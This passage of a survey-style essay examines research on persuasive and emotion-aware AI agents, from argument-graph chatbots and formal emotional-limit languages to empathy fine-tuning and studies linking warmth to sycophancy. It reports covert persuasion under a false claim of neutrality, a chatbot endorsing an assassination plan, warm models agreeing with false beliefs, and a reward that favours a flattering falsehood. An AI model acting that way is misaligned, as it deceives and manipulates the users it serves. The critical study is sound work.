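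The last row of the table concerns who controls the mitigator. Kampik and colleagues suggest that an advertising-funded company could build both agents itself, or open its system to outside software that defends users. A company that builds both can set the value assigned to the vodka ad's harm, and any value above 3.33 gets the ad shown. Outside software would be more trustworthy, but it can only threaten to end the session, which is a weak threat if the user depends on the service or the company can show the ad anyway. Kampik and colleagues suggest that consumer choice or regulation might give companies a reason to adopt such agents.

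The design also represents the user's preferences but not their feelings. The −100 might stand for the risk of a relapse, but the agent cannot tell whether the user is ashamed, craving a drink or amused by the ad. In the terms used earlier, the agent has compassionate concern in a functional sense but very little cognitive empathy. The design limits which option the persuader may choose, but not how that option influences the user. The university ad might make people afraid of being left behind by their friends, and the graph and utilities might not show this.

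Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are illustrations and do not yet solve a practical problem. The agents work only with others of the same design and cannot handle malicious ones. In 2019 Kampik was still planning to test them with people. The design does show how an operator could give up some of its own advantage in a way others can check, which a better user model alone does not provide.

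### Choosing arguments for their effect

Other researchers have used argument graphs for the opposite purpose, persuasion. Kampik and colleagues contrast their agent with one by Black and Atkinson, which models another agent's preferences only to choose more persuasive arguments and does not try to compromise. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, describes a 2008 chatbot that searched an argument graph for the best route to persuading its user and updated its record of the user's beliefs whenever the user agreed or disagreed.

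Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, developed this approach in detail. Their user model contains a person's beliefs and concerns, which are the things that matter to that person. A student who refuses to give up smoking may believe that quitting would make her lose weight or that she would gain it, and an adviser needs to know which belief to counter. Concerns matter when several arguments are equally believable. Someone raising money for a hospital who stops a professor near a university might do better to mention cancer research than hearing equipment.

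Their chatbot argued about tuition fees at British universities, which were then £9,000 a year. The researchers asked other people how strongly they believed each of 146 arguments and which concerns each argument raised. They also had 110 people rank the concerns and complete a short personality test. They trained decision trees on these answers to predict a new user's priorities. One tree used conscientiousness and neuroticism to predict whether someone cared more about the economy or about fairness.

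During a conversation, the user picked counterarguments from a menu. The chatbot then simulated up to 1,000 ways the conversation might continue and chose the reply with the best expected effect on the user's beliefs and concerns. Hadoux and colleagues wanted to predict what would persuade people, who are free to ignore a good argument, so they deliberately avoided choosing replies by rules like Dung's, which determine which arguments people ought to accept.

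In the experiment, 126 people talked to this chatbot and 119 talked to one that picked its counterarguments at random. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view, and participants rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after. Opinions moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.162 points with the tailored chatbot and 0.139 with the random one. With the tailored chatbot, 51.6% of people moved in the intended direction and 41.3% moved the other way, compared with 48.7% and 37.0% with the random one.

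The before-to-after change was statistically significant only for the tailored chatbot, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude from this that tailoring works. But this does not show that the tailored chatbot did better than the random one, and the difference between them was only 0.023 points on a six-point range. The tailored chatbot also answered all of the user's arguments in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the random one. Among those conversations, the random chatbot produced the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165.

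By Dung's rules, the chatbot won the complete conversations, since it had an unanswered reply to everything the user said. Yet only 56% of the people who lost to the tailored chatbot in this way moved towards its position. An agent that wins the argument on the graph may leave the user's opinion unchanged, so the graph is a poor measure of the agent's influence.

Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) found that information about when to use each argument could make a chatbot more persuasive. *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots* (Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans) describes a chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter that identified the worry behind an objection to the Covid-19 vaccine and replied to that worry. It was more persuasive than a web page listing the ten most common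 replies. But the paper also describes a study of genetically modified food in which people who could read all the objections and replies changed their attitudes more than those who clicked only on the objections that interested them.

Language models can write the arguments themselves, which removes much of the preparation that Hadoux and colleagues needed. *ARGUS* (2026) presents a system that plans its arguments around a model of the audience, and acknowledges that the same modelling "can also enable manipulation".

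In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers needed only a few instructions to make a language model try to change users' moral judgments. They told it to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and gave it the user's rating, from 1 to 9, of how immoral an event was. The model had to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5 without revealing the direction. It had five minutes to do this, politely, through questions and comparisons. According to the paper's title, the changes lasted. The direction did not depend on the user's interests, and the claim of neutrality concealed the aim.

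### Learning the user model from the argument

Hadoux and colleagues had to survey hundreds of people before their chatbot could model anyone. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a method that learns about a user from the argument itself. Persona starts with a list of views the user might hold and gives each the same probability. Every time either side makes an argument, it updates these probabilities according to how confident the user is in that argument.

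In one example, there are eight possible views, each with a probability of 0.125, and two of them fit the agent's argument. The user says that her confidence in the argument is 0.6. Persona first corrects this figure because people tend, to varying degrees, to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the example's settings, 0.6 becomes 0.67. Persona then divides 0.67 equally between the two views that fit the argument, giving each about 0.335, and divides the remaining 0.33 among the other six, giving each 0.055. If the user replies with an argument of her own, the agent updates the probabilities again.

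Tang and colleagues tested Persona on 184 people who argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, picked a counterargument from three options and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona learned each person's settings from the earlier rounds and used them to predict the next ranking. It predicted rankings better than two earlier methods by Hunter.

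The personal settings helped less consistently. They improved predictions of the rankings in rounds two to four, but not significantly in round five. Persona was no better than the same method without the correction at predicting how much participants believed individual arguments. It also relied on people rating their confidence and choosing from menus, so a chatbot would have to get this information from ordinary conversation instead.

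Persona was meant to help AI systems explain themselves, and a system that knows what a user already believes can explain things better. But Tang and colleagues also plan to use the learned models "to generate more persuasive arguments". The update rule doesn't distinguish between these uses. A user who argues back to resist such an agent also gives it more information about how to persuade her.

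### A health companion that asks before it pushes

Restricting how an agent may argue is another way to protect the user. Kilic, Weck and colleagues, including Kampik and Lindgren, later studied this for a digital companion that encourages people to exercise more and manage stress. In *Argument-based human–AI collaboration for supporting behavior change to improve health* (2023), they asked 122 people in Scandinavia what they wanted from such a companion, and nine experts in fields such as nursing and public health tried a prototype.

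People wanted different things from the agent. When they could choose more than one role, 61% wanted an assistant that keeps track of things, 57% a coach, 39% a health expert and 23% a friendly companion. Of the 82 people asked about the agent's manner, about 10% wanted it to be very empathic, while between 40% and 60% wanted it not to be particularly empathic. About half wanted it to challenge them to some degree. How ready someone was to change their behaviour did not clearly predict any of these preferences.

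These answers were mostly about an imagined agent. The experts who used the prototype tended to prefer the friendly and empathic characters, and their favourite was both empathic and challenging. They disagreed sharply about an unfriendly character that pushed hard. Some found it fun and "a little evil", while others called it "terrible". One expert thought harsh comments could be all right once the user felt safe and trusted the companion.

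Kilic and colleagues turned these findings into two patterns of argument. When a user gives a reason for not doing what she had planned, the agent can argue from a "position to support" and agree that today is not a good day for it. Or it can argue from a "position to create tension" and try to make her uncomfortable enough to go ahead. Even if the agent calculates that pressure would work best, it may use the second pattern only if the user has said beforehand that she wants to be challenged.

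In one example, a woman called Jane has planned to walk her dog and wants a companion agent that is empathic but sometimes pushy. If she says the weather is bad, the agent may answer that people are not made of sugar. If she had asked for a gentle companion, the agent would have to accept her excuse or find a kinder reply.

This rule limits the kind of pressure that Irving uses on Tonya, and Jane also chose the goal herself. But she consented to a general style, not to each use of it. The application records whom she plans to do an activity with, partly so that the agent knows who might be disappointed if she does not go. For Jane this is the dog, and an agent with permission to create tension could make her feel guilty about disappointing it. Someone who asks for a tough coach on a good day may not want one when exhausted, so Jane would need an easy way to withdraw her permission. She can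 change the subject to what she needs at the moment, which helps if the agent responds properly.

Asking permission may also make the agent more persuasive. Al Anaissy and colleagues cite research by Kaptein and others in which people complied more when they chose the influence strategy themselves than when a system predicted which one would suit them. Kilic and colleagues had not yet measured whether their companion changed anyone's behaviour, and planned a randomised trial to find out.

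### Showing the user the graph

Al Anaissy and colleagues propose a chatbot that would let users inspect the argument after the conversation ends. It would show a graph of everything both sides had argued and which arguments attack which. Each of the chatbot's arguments would be labelled with its source and the persuasive strategy behind it, and the user would rate how ethical she found it from 0 to 1.

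In one example, a chatbot recommends meditation to the busy head of a start-up. It says it understands that he may feel he has no time, and that even a few minutes a day would help. In the graph, this is labelled as an emotional appeal with no source and rated 0.6. A later argument that cites health experts and links to a government website is rated 0.9.

Such a graph would make some kinds of concealment harder. Users could notice that an important claim had no source, or that the chatbot had answered their objections mainly with flattery. But they would see the graph only after the chatbot had influenced them, and the chatbot itself would supply the labels. The graph would also omit any argument the chatbot had withheld. For the user with the resignation letter, that might be the fact that the operator earned more if she kept talking.

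Al Anaissy and colleagues have not tested the proposal with users. They see persuasion as one of its benefits, because they expect transparency to increase trust, which could make the chatbot more effective. They would also use the ratings to predict which strategies each person finds acceptable. Designers could then remove arguments that people consider unethical, but a less scrupulous operator could use the same ratings to find the strategies a user is least likely to object to.

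## How an agent limits the emotions it may cause

The university ad in Kampik and colleagues' example could win the argument and still persuade people by making them afraid of being left behind. To prevent this, a designer would have to specify which emotional changes an agent may cause, and the agent would have to predict the emotional effect of each message before sending it. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) presents C-MT (Mind Transition Language), which lets a designer describe how actions change a person's mental state and forbid some of those changes. A program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the agent's goal without causing a forbidden change.

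### Four values for an emotion

C-MT can work with different psychological theories. In their main case study, Brännström and Nieves use Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, which they read as explaining emotions by four dimensions:

- Importance (they call it "need consistency") is how much the situation matters to the person's needs. It can be high, low or undecided.
- Attainability ("goal consistency") is how achievable the person's goals seem. It has the same three values.
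- Accountability is who or what caused the situation: the person herself, someone else, the environment, or undecided.
- Control is how easily the person can influence the situation. It can be high, low or undecided.

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 possible configurations. Sixteen emotions have a configuration of their own or share one, including these five:

| Emotion | Importance | Attainability | Accountability | Control |
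|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | High | Low | Someone else | High |
| Fear | Undecided | Low | Environment | Low |
| Joy | High | High | Environment | Undecided |
| Liking | Undecided | High | Someone else | Undecided |
| Guilt | High | High | Self | High |

The user with the resignation letter fits the row for anger. The humiliation matters a great deal to her, her colleagues' respect seems out of reach, she blames her boss, and she feels she can act by resigning.

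Some of the labels are doubtful. Joy and relief have the same four values, so the model does not distinguish them. The values for guilt are also odd, since a person who has an important goal within reach, through her own actions and under her control, would more often feel proud. Brännström and Nieves treat the labels as an aid for human readers, and their program uses only the four values.

### How a forbidden change becomes code

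A C-MT description contains rules about effects, such as "an affirmation raises importance from undecided to high". It can also contain a new kind of rule, "forbids to cause", under which a person's mental state may not have certain values at the next step if it has certain other values now. The rule applies whichever action would cause the change, so it covers both direct and indirect effects.

C-MT enforces these rules by translating them into answer set programming. An answer set program lists facts, rules and constraints rather than steps for the computer to take, and a solver looks for every combination of statements that fits the whole program. For example, someone planning a dinner could specify that each guest needs one chair and that two particular guests must not sit together. The solver would return every acceptable seating plan or report that there is none. Each acceptable combination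 is called an answer set, and in C-MT it describes a whole sequence of actions and mental states.

One of the rules in the case study is that low attainability forbids to cause high control. In slightly shortened code, this becomes:

`:- holds(control(high), T+1), holds(attainability(low), T).`

The symbol `:-` with nothing before it means that the conditions after it must not all hold. The solver therefore discards any sequence in which attainability is low at one step and control is high at the next. Low attainability and high control occur together in anger, frustration, disgust and shame, so the rule keeps the agent from causing these emotions.

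Brännström and Nieves prove that the answer sets correspond one to one with the sequences that a C-MT description permits, so the translation should not add or lose any. If every sequence that reaches a goal breaks a rule, the solver finds no plan.

### Hedonic and utilitarian rules

The designer still has to decide which emotional changes to forbid. Brännström and Nieves compare two approaches from psychology. Hedonic emotion regulation aims to increase pleasant emotion and reduce unpleasant emotion. Utilitarian emotion regulation accepts an unpleasant emotion for a later gain, as when someone stays angry to get through a confrontation. *Emotional Reasoning in an Action Language for Emotion-Aware Planning* (Brännström and Nieves, 2022), an earlier version of the work, had only the hedonic approach and called the changes it allowed "safe".

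The two sets of rules in the 2026 paper are roughly as follows:

| Dimension | Hedonic rules | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | May rise only if attainability is high | May change only to high |
| Attainability | May not fall | May change only to low or undecided, and only if importance is high |
| Accountability | No rule of its own | May change only to self or environment, and to environment only if control is high |
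| Control | May not be high after attainability was low, or in most cases after importance exceeded attainability | May change only to high |

This table follows the comments in the code because the paper's formal definitions reverse several rules. In the code, low attainability forbids high importance at the next step. In the formal definition, high importance forbids every value of attainability at the next step, which would leave a joyful person with no permitted next state. The utilitarian definition similarly forbids importance from rising to high, which is the one change the code is meant to encourage.

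The mix-up affects the paper's main safety result. Brännström and Nieves try to prove that if importance starts no higher than attainability, the hedonic rules will keep it that way. Their proof uses the reversed definition, which makes the claim false, since a person with low values for both could move to high importance and low attainability. With the rules as the comments describe them, the claim is true because importance can rise only when attainability is already high, and attainability never falls.

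Even then, the hedonic guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. Of the 108 configurations, 72 satisfy it. They include distress, disgust and shame, in which importance and attainability are both low, as well as guilt. The utilitarian guarantee is much narrower. It requires high importance, high control and accountability assigned to the self or the environment, which leaves six configurations. Only two of these, frustration and guilt, have names.

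### What the solver finds

Brännström and Nieves tested both sets of rules by having the solver search for a six-step plan from each of the 16 named emotions to every emotion, including itself. The 512 searches, 256 for each set of rules, took an average of 0.012 seconds. Under the hedonic rules, the solver could reach hope, joy, relief, liking, pride and guilt from every starting emotion, but could never reach anger, frustration or shame. Under the utilitarian rules, it could reach frustration from every starting emotion, but could never reach hope or fear.

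Brännström and Nieves point out that these patterns agree with psychological research on the two approaches. The agreement is weak support, because they based the rules on that research and no people took part in the test. The searches show what an agent could do while obeying the rules, if its predictions about people were right.

One of the hedonic plans moves a user from anger to liking. With the user who wants to resign, the chatbot would first reduce her sense of control and then persuade her that the humiliation matters little. Next it would restore some of that control, convince her that what she wants is within reach, and let the matter seem a little more important again. She would end up liking the boss who humiliated her, and the chatbot would have followed the hedonic rules at every step.

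In their first two steps, by contrast, the utilitarian plans most often change who or what the person holds responsible. The rules let responsibility move to the person herself or to circumstances, but never to somebody else. This might benefit an employer who provides the chatbot to its staff, because the chatbot would not shift blame onto the employer.

### One conversation under both sets of rules

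Brännström and Nieves also check a real conversation between a chatbot and a man who received a nine-year sentence over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot. In the excerpt they use, he writes that he believes killing the Queen is his purpose, and the chatbot calls this "very wise". When he asks why, it praises his training. When he asks whether he could do it even at Windsor, it says he can.

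The analysis starts him in the configuration for anger and gives each message a label and a predicted effect. For the chatbot's three messages, the results are:

| Chatbot's message | Predicted change in the user | Hedonic rules | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses his purpose | Importance and control fall from high to undecided (guilt to pride) | Pass | Fail |
| Praises his training | Accountability moves to himself, and control rises from low to undecided (hope to pride) | Pass | Fail |
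| Says he can do it | Importance rises to high, and control rises from low to undecided (hope to joy) | Pass | Fail |

So the hedonic rules would have allowed an agent to send all three messages, but the utilitarian rules reject them. Brännström and Nieves suggest that this combination could help to recognise unsafe influence. They interpret it as a sign that the chatbot keeps agreeing with the user and avoids confronting him.

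But a chatbot could use the same combination to encourage a nervous student before an exam, by endorsing her plan, praising her preparation and telling her she can do it. This would get the same labels and verdicts, because nothing in this example represents what the person intends to do.

The utilitarian verdicts also depend on effects that Brännström and Nieves wrote by hand. The second and third messages fail because the user's sense of control rises only to undecided. Brännström and Nieves could at least as naturally have assumed that "Yes, you can" raises it to high. If praise and encouragement both had this effect, the two messages would pass the utilitarian rules as the comments describe them, although the chatbot would be even more dangerous.

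### Estimating how a therapy session will go

C-MT treats the effect of each action as certain, which Brännström and Nieves list as one of its limitations. Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) use probabilities instead in *Do You Understand How I Feel?*. They want developers to state what an empathic therapy chatbot should achieve and to check whether it is likely to do so before anyone uses it.

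Dettori and colleagues' framework begins by extracting four features from recorded dialogues: the phase of the session, the speaker's dialogue act (such as asking or informing), the length of each utterance and the speaker's emotional state. For the first experiments, they took phases and acts from MEMO, a collection of annotated counselling conversations. They estimated valence with a model trained on another collection, IEMOCAP, and used the speech recordings in IEMOCAP to work out how long utterances last.

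The framework then builds a probabilistic model of the session, with one part for the patient and one for the therapist. In each phase *i*, a speaker performs act *j* with some probability, and the act leads to a next phase *k* with some probability. The chance of taking that route is

*P*(*j* | *i*) × *P*(*k* | *i*, *j*)

and both factors come from how often these events occur in the recorded conversations. While a phase lasts, the patient's valence changes continuously according to an equation. This mixture of sudden jumps and gradual change makes the model a "stochastic hybrid automaton".

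A program simulates many sessions with this model and estimates the probability of meeting three empathy requirements:

1. The therapist uses sympathetic reasoning at some point.
2. The session ends with the patient's valence above a minimum.
3. The patient's valence stays above a minimum for at least a set time.

Dettori and colleagues compared three strategies for choosing the therapist's next act. The random strategy is a baseline. The data-driven strategy chooses acts as often as they occur in the recorded conversations, and the high-valence strategy always picks the act that should improve the patient's valence most. The estimated probabilities were:

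| Requirement | Random | Data-driven | High-valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic reasoning occurs | 67.0–76.6% | 67.2–76.8% | 74.1–83.5% |
| Session ends in a positive state | 16.9–26.4% | 10.1–19.2% | 19.9–29.5% |
| Positive state lasts long enough | 86.4–95.0% | 91.1–98.7% | 93.9–100.0% |

Dettori and colleagues report that the high-valence strategy did best on all three requirements, but its range overlaps with the other strategy's in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it is more likely than the data-driven strategy to end the session in a positive state, though the estimated probability of that outcome is still below 30%. Two of the requirements are also based on valence, so a strategy that maximises valence in the same model should do well on them.

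The data-driven strategy follows the habits of real counsellors, yet it did about as well as choosing at random. Dettori and colleagues attribute this partly to the neutral tone of the conversations. They also suspect that therapists are trying to do more than improve valence, and say that they may need a different objective. This seems right, since a therapist may ask a grieving patient to talk about the person who died, which is likely to make the patient feel worse for a while.

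The paper defines empathy as the ability to match another person's emotional state, but none of the three requirements measures matching. A cheerful therapist who never noticed the patient's sadness could meet the second and third requirements if the patient's estimated valence went up.

The strategy selects only the type of act, and a language model would have to write the words. Dettori and colleagues had not yet built that part. A session could therefore meet all three requirements in simulation even if the chatbot's sympathetic remarks were false or served the operator.

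### What each kind of rule lets through

A rule that only requires an agent to raise valence permits flattery. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that her resignation letter is brilliant and that other employers will compete to hire her. This makes her goals seem more attainable, so the hedonic rules allow it whether or not it is true. It would be sycophancy, which language model training can also encourage.

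The hedonic rules would also block some honest messages. If her contract requires three months' notice, or if few companies in her field are hiring, telling her so would probably make her goals seem less attainable. The rules do not allow attainability to fall, so a limit intended to protect her would make the chatbot withhold facts she needs before she decides.

The utilitarian rules allow more of this honesty, but they do not specify who should gain from the distress. A friend who wants the user to make a formal complaint might tell her that the humiliation matters, that things at work will not improve by themselves, and that she can do something about it. The recruiter, who is paid for each placement, could say the same things to get her to resign tonight. Both would raise importance and control, lower attainability and make her feel that the next step is up to her. Both would satisfy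 the rules, because her emotional state changes in the same way.

Applying both guarantees does not solve the problem. Only two of the 108 configurations satisfy both; one is labelled guilt and the other has no name. Even if that label is wrong and the person would feel proud, the four values do not include whether she has been told the truth or who benefits. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves have a separate method for tracking changes in a person's beliefs.

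An agent could help by letting the user decide when it may cause her discomfort, as Kilic and colleagues' health companion does. She could accept utilitarian rules for a goal she has chosen, such as preparing for a difficult meeting, and hedonic rules late at night. This would at least tie the distress to her own purpose, although the agent could still mislead her about how well the distress serves it.

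### Should a machine regulate emotions at all?

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that conversational AI should not regulate people's emotions. They object especially to systems that soothe unpleasant emotions and amplify pleasant ones by default. In their view, emotions reveal to people what they value, show others how they see the world, and motivate them to act. For example, if a boss refuses to promote the best candidate because of her gender, anger can lead a colleague to complain to the personnel department. An "emotional pacifier" would soothe the colleague's anger without correcting the injustice.

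They also argue that whether to encourage an emotion depends on whether it is appropriate, and that even pleasant emotions can be inappropriate, such as pride in the maths marks of a nephew who cheated. Fear can be unreasonable, and justified anger can still be unwise to show to a person holding a gun. A good friend also considers character, and might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for herself but discourage pride in someone arrogant.

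Curry and Cercas Curry think that an AI system cannot make these judgments because it does not understand the emotions. It cannot reliably foresee the consequences of changing them, and nobody can hold it responsible for its mistakes. They accept that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy and education, two of the main uses developers have in mind.

The argument from understanding looks weaker than it did in 2022. In *CAREBench*, for example, language models predicted people's appraisals slightly better than human readers did. But predicting that someone blames her boss is different from judging whether she is right to, and Curry and Cercas Curry's objection is mainly about such judgments. A chatbot also can't easily avoid affecting emotions. A flat reply to an angry person may calm her, hurt her or make her angrier, so a developer's decision to reject empathic replies still affects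 users' emotions.

Formal limits can answer part of the objection about responsibility. A written rule lets an inspector see which emotional changes the designers decided to allow, and the company cannot blame an unpredictable model for a change that its own rules permit. A rule can also be useful without a deep understanding of emotion. For example, an operator could forbid an agent from making users feel guilty about ending a conversation, and would not need to decide when guilt is appropriate.

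But the agent would still have to recognise guilt. C-MT's guarantees apply to the state the agent attributes to the user, so they fail when the attribution is wrong. This is a particular problem for accountability and control, which were among the appraisals the models in *CAREBench* predicted least accurately.

It is even harder for formal limits to account for whether an emotion is warranted. The "forbids to cause" rules relate one mental state to the next and leave out whether the user's view of her situation is correct. C-MT has another kind of rule that can block an action based on observable facts, which a designer could use to stop the chatbot from soothing a user's anger while a harassment complaint is unresolved. Someone would still have to decide which facts make anger worth keeping, and Curry and Cercas Curry's argument gives a good reason to leave that decision to people who know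 the user and her workplace.

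## How language models learn empathic replies, and how rewards distort them

Formal limits like C-MT's can reject a message, but a language model still has to write it. Developers usually train the model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the developer scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

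### Imitating empathic people

Pretraining teaches a model a good deal about emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that knowing how a person feels makes it easier to predict what they will write next, since a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one. But internet forums contain both cruel and kind replies to distressed people, so developers use example conversations to teach the model to write kind ones.

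An early source of examples was EmpatheticDialogues, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in 2019. It contains about 25,000 short conversations in which one crowdworker describes an emotional situation and another responds. A year later, Ashish Sharma and colleagues introduced EPITOME, which scores a reply on three components:

- Emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern, such as "I'm so sorry he did that to you."
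- Interpretation shows an understanding of the person's experience, such as "It must have been humiliating with everyone watching."
- Exploration asks about something the person has not said, such as "Are you dreading seeing them tomorrow?"

None of these components depends on whether the reply is true or whose interests it serves. A recruiter who wanted the user with the resignation letter to quit tonight could score well on all three, and exploration would help him find out what she fears.

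Language models can now write the examples they learn from. Chen (2026), in *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics*, presents SYNTHEMPATHY, a collection of 106,000 empathic dialogues made without crowdworkers. Chen started with sentences about sources of stress from an existing dataset and had Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model, turn each into 20 stories. After Chen removed duplicates, a model rewrote the stories as first-person accounts and answered each in the style of one of four kinds of psychotherapy. A reply based on cognitive behavioural therapy might ask a user whether one bad meeting proves that her colleagues have lost respect for her, while one based on person-centred therapy would be more likely to reflect her feelings back to her.

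Chen scored replies for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration, and reported that fine-tuning another open model, Mistral 7B, on the dialogues improved its emotional reaction score. Synthetic data makes it easier to cover many situations and to adapt an agent's style. But the people in the stories are invented, so there is no one who can report whether a reply helped.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

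Imitating warm replies may have side effects even if every example is accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

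They then asked the original and warm models questions with clear answers. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one illustration, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

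Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether fine-tuning itself had raised the error rates. These models' error rates changed by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease. This suggests that warmth caused the additional errors, although the cold replies were also more direct and concise. Prompting a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

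Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models on each of three versions. One version kept the original replies, one made every reply warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject. Training on the original replies reduced accuracy on common misconceptions at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 74% to 65% with either. On trivia, two of the three models did worse with the warm version.

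Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between long chats and short factual questions. They may well be right about their own models, but the mismatch does not explain why cold training did so little harm in the earlier study. One possible reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations for the cold test, so fine-tuning may have disturbed those models less.

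Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. The adaptive version used a direct tone for maths, a firm one for questions that invite sycophancy, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Even the uniformly warm version hardly affected accuracy on common misconceptions, but it did affect honesty. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. The best possible score is 1.

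| Model | Before training | Chats: original | Chats: warm | Chats: adaptive | Matched tasks: warm | Matched tasks: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The uniformly warm model was less honest than the adaptive one in all six comparisons. Some of the gaps are small, and the test has only 125 items, but a mismatch in the data is unlikely to explain the pattern, because each pair of models learned from the same conversations or prompts. Warm training on the matched tasks also reduced honesty in all three models. So warmth does not explain some of the factual errors, but it still appears to make models less likely to state what they believe.

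One proposed remedy is to train a model to be warm when someone needs comfort and direct when someone needs a fact. A prompt along these lines gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score, while a prompt to be warm all the time reduced its accuracy from 73% to 62%. Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Even with the best prompt, 89% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 77% of Llama's were sycophantic. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. At best, it raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%.

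The user with the resignation letter often needs comfort and a fact in the same message, and the sadness result suggests that a warm model is most likely to make a mistake in such cases.

### Training a negotiator to use emotions

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference training adds pairs of outputs, with one marked as better. *PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) uses preference training to build an agent that responds to emotions while negotiating over job offers or camping supplies. In the job interviews, the agent represents the employer and the user is the candidate.

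Before each reply, PRISMA writes out a chain of reasoning. It identifies the user's emotion, what triggered it and how the user sees the situation. It then considers another point of view, reframes any limiting beliefs, picks one of 12 strategies and explains the choice. In one example, a confident candidate wants a high salary. PRISMA connects this to a wish for recognition and leadership, chooses "positive framing", and makes a counteroffer that emphasises promotion and growth.

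Kajare and colleagues had ChatGPT write the training dialogues, based on examples by human annotators, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on them. The model then wrote several chains of reasoning for each of a further set of conversations. A chain counted as preferred if it led to a reply very similar to the one in the dataset, and as rejected if the reply was very different. The next step, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

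−log σ( *β* [ log( π′(*r*⁺ | *c*) / π(*r*⁺ | *c*) ) − log( π′(*r*⁻ | *c*) / π(*r*⁻ | *c*) ) ] )

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the preferred and rejected chains, and π and π′ give their probabilities before and after the update. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the update raises the preferred chain's probability by a larger factor than the rejected chain's. The constant *β* controls how far the model moves from where it began. Kajare and colleagues then add the model's best new chains to the training data, retrain Llama-2-7b from the beginning and repeat the process.

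Human evaluators rated PRISMA slightly above a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. In job negotiations, PRISMA scored 4.55 out of 5 for emotional appropriateness, compared with 4.38 for the other version, and 4.30 compared with 4.12 for fairness of the outcome. Kajare and colleagues have not yet run controlled studies with users, so it is unclear how candidates would do with a real salary at stake.

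Kajare and colleagues say that PRISMA must not pressure, coerce or manipulate, and that it aims for agreements that benefit both sides. Annotators removed dialogues they rated below 3 out of 5 for fairness. But the preference signal measures only how closely a reply resembles the one in the dataset. If an employer substituted replies that talk anxious candidates into low salaries, the same procedure would teach the model to imitate those replies. The researchers also want users to see the reasoning, which could help a candidate notice that PRISMA brought up promotion in response to her salary demand.

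### When the false reply earns more

Most chatbots learn from ratings of their replies, not from resemblance to a reference. Suppose the user with the resignation letter knows that her contract requires three months' notice, and asks whether she can leave tomorrow without any consequences. The chatbot might give either of two replies:

- The false reply is "Of course you can. After what he did, nobody could hold you to that."
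- The true reply is "No wonder you want to get out. But leaving without notice could cost you money, so let's look at the contract before you send anything."

The developer's reward combines accuracy with the approval the user is likely to give, such as a thumbs-up. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, then

reward = *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × approval

The numbers below are invented. The user likes both replies, but she prefers the one that lets her leave.

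| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Reward if *w* = 0.5 | Reward if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| True | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The true reply wins if accuracy has half the weight, but the false one wins if *w* is below about 0.23.

A lead of 0.04 may look harmless, but optimisation can magnify it. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *β* is the strength of this penalty, the best policy satisfies

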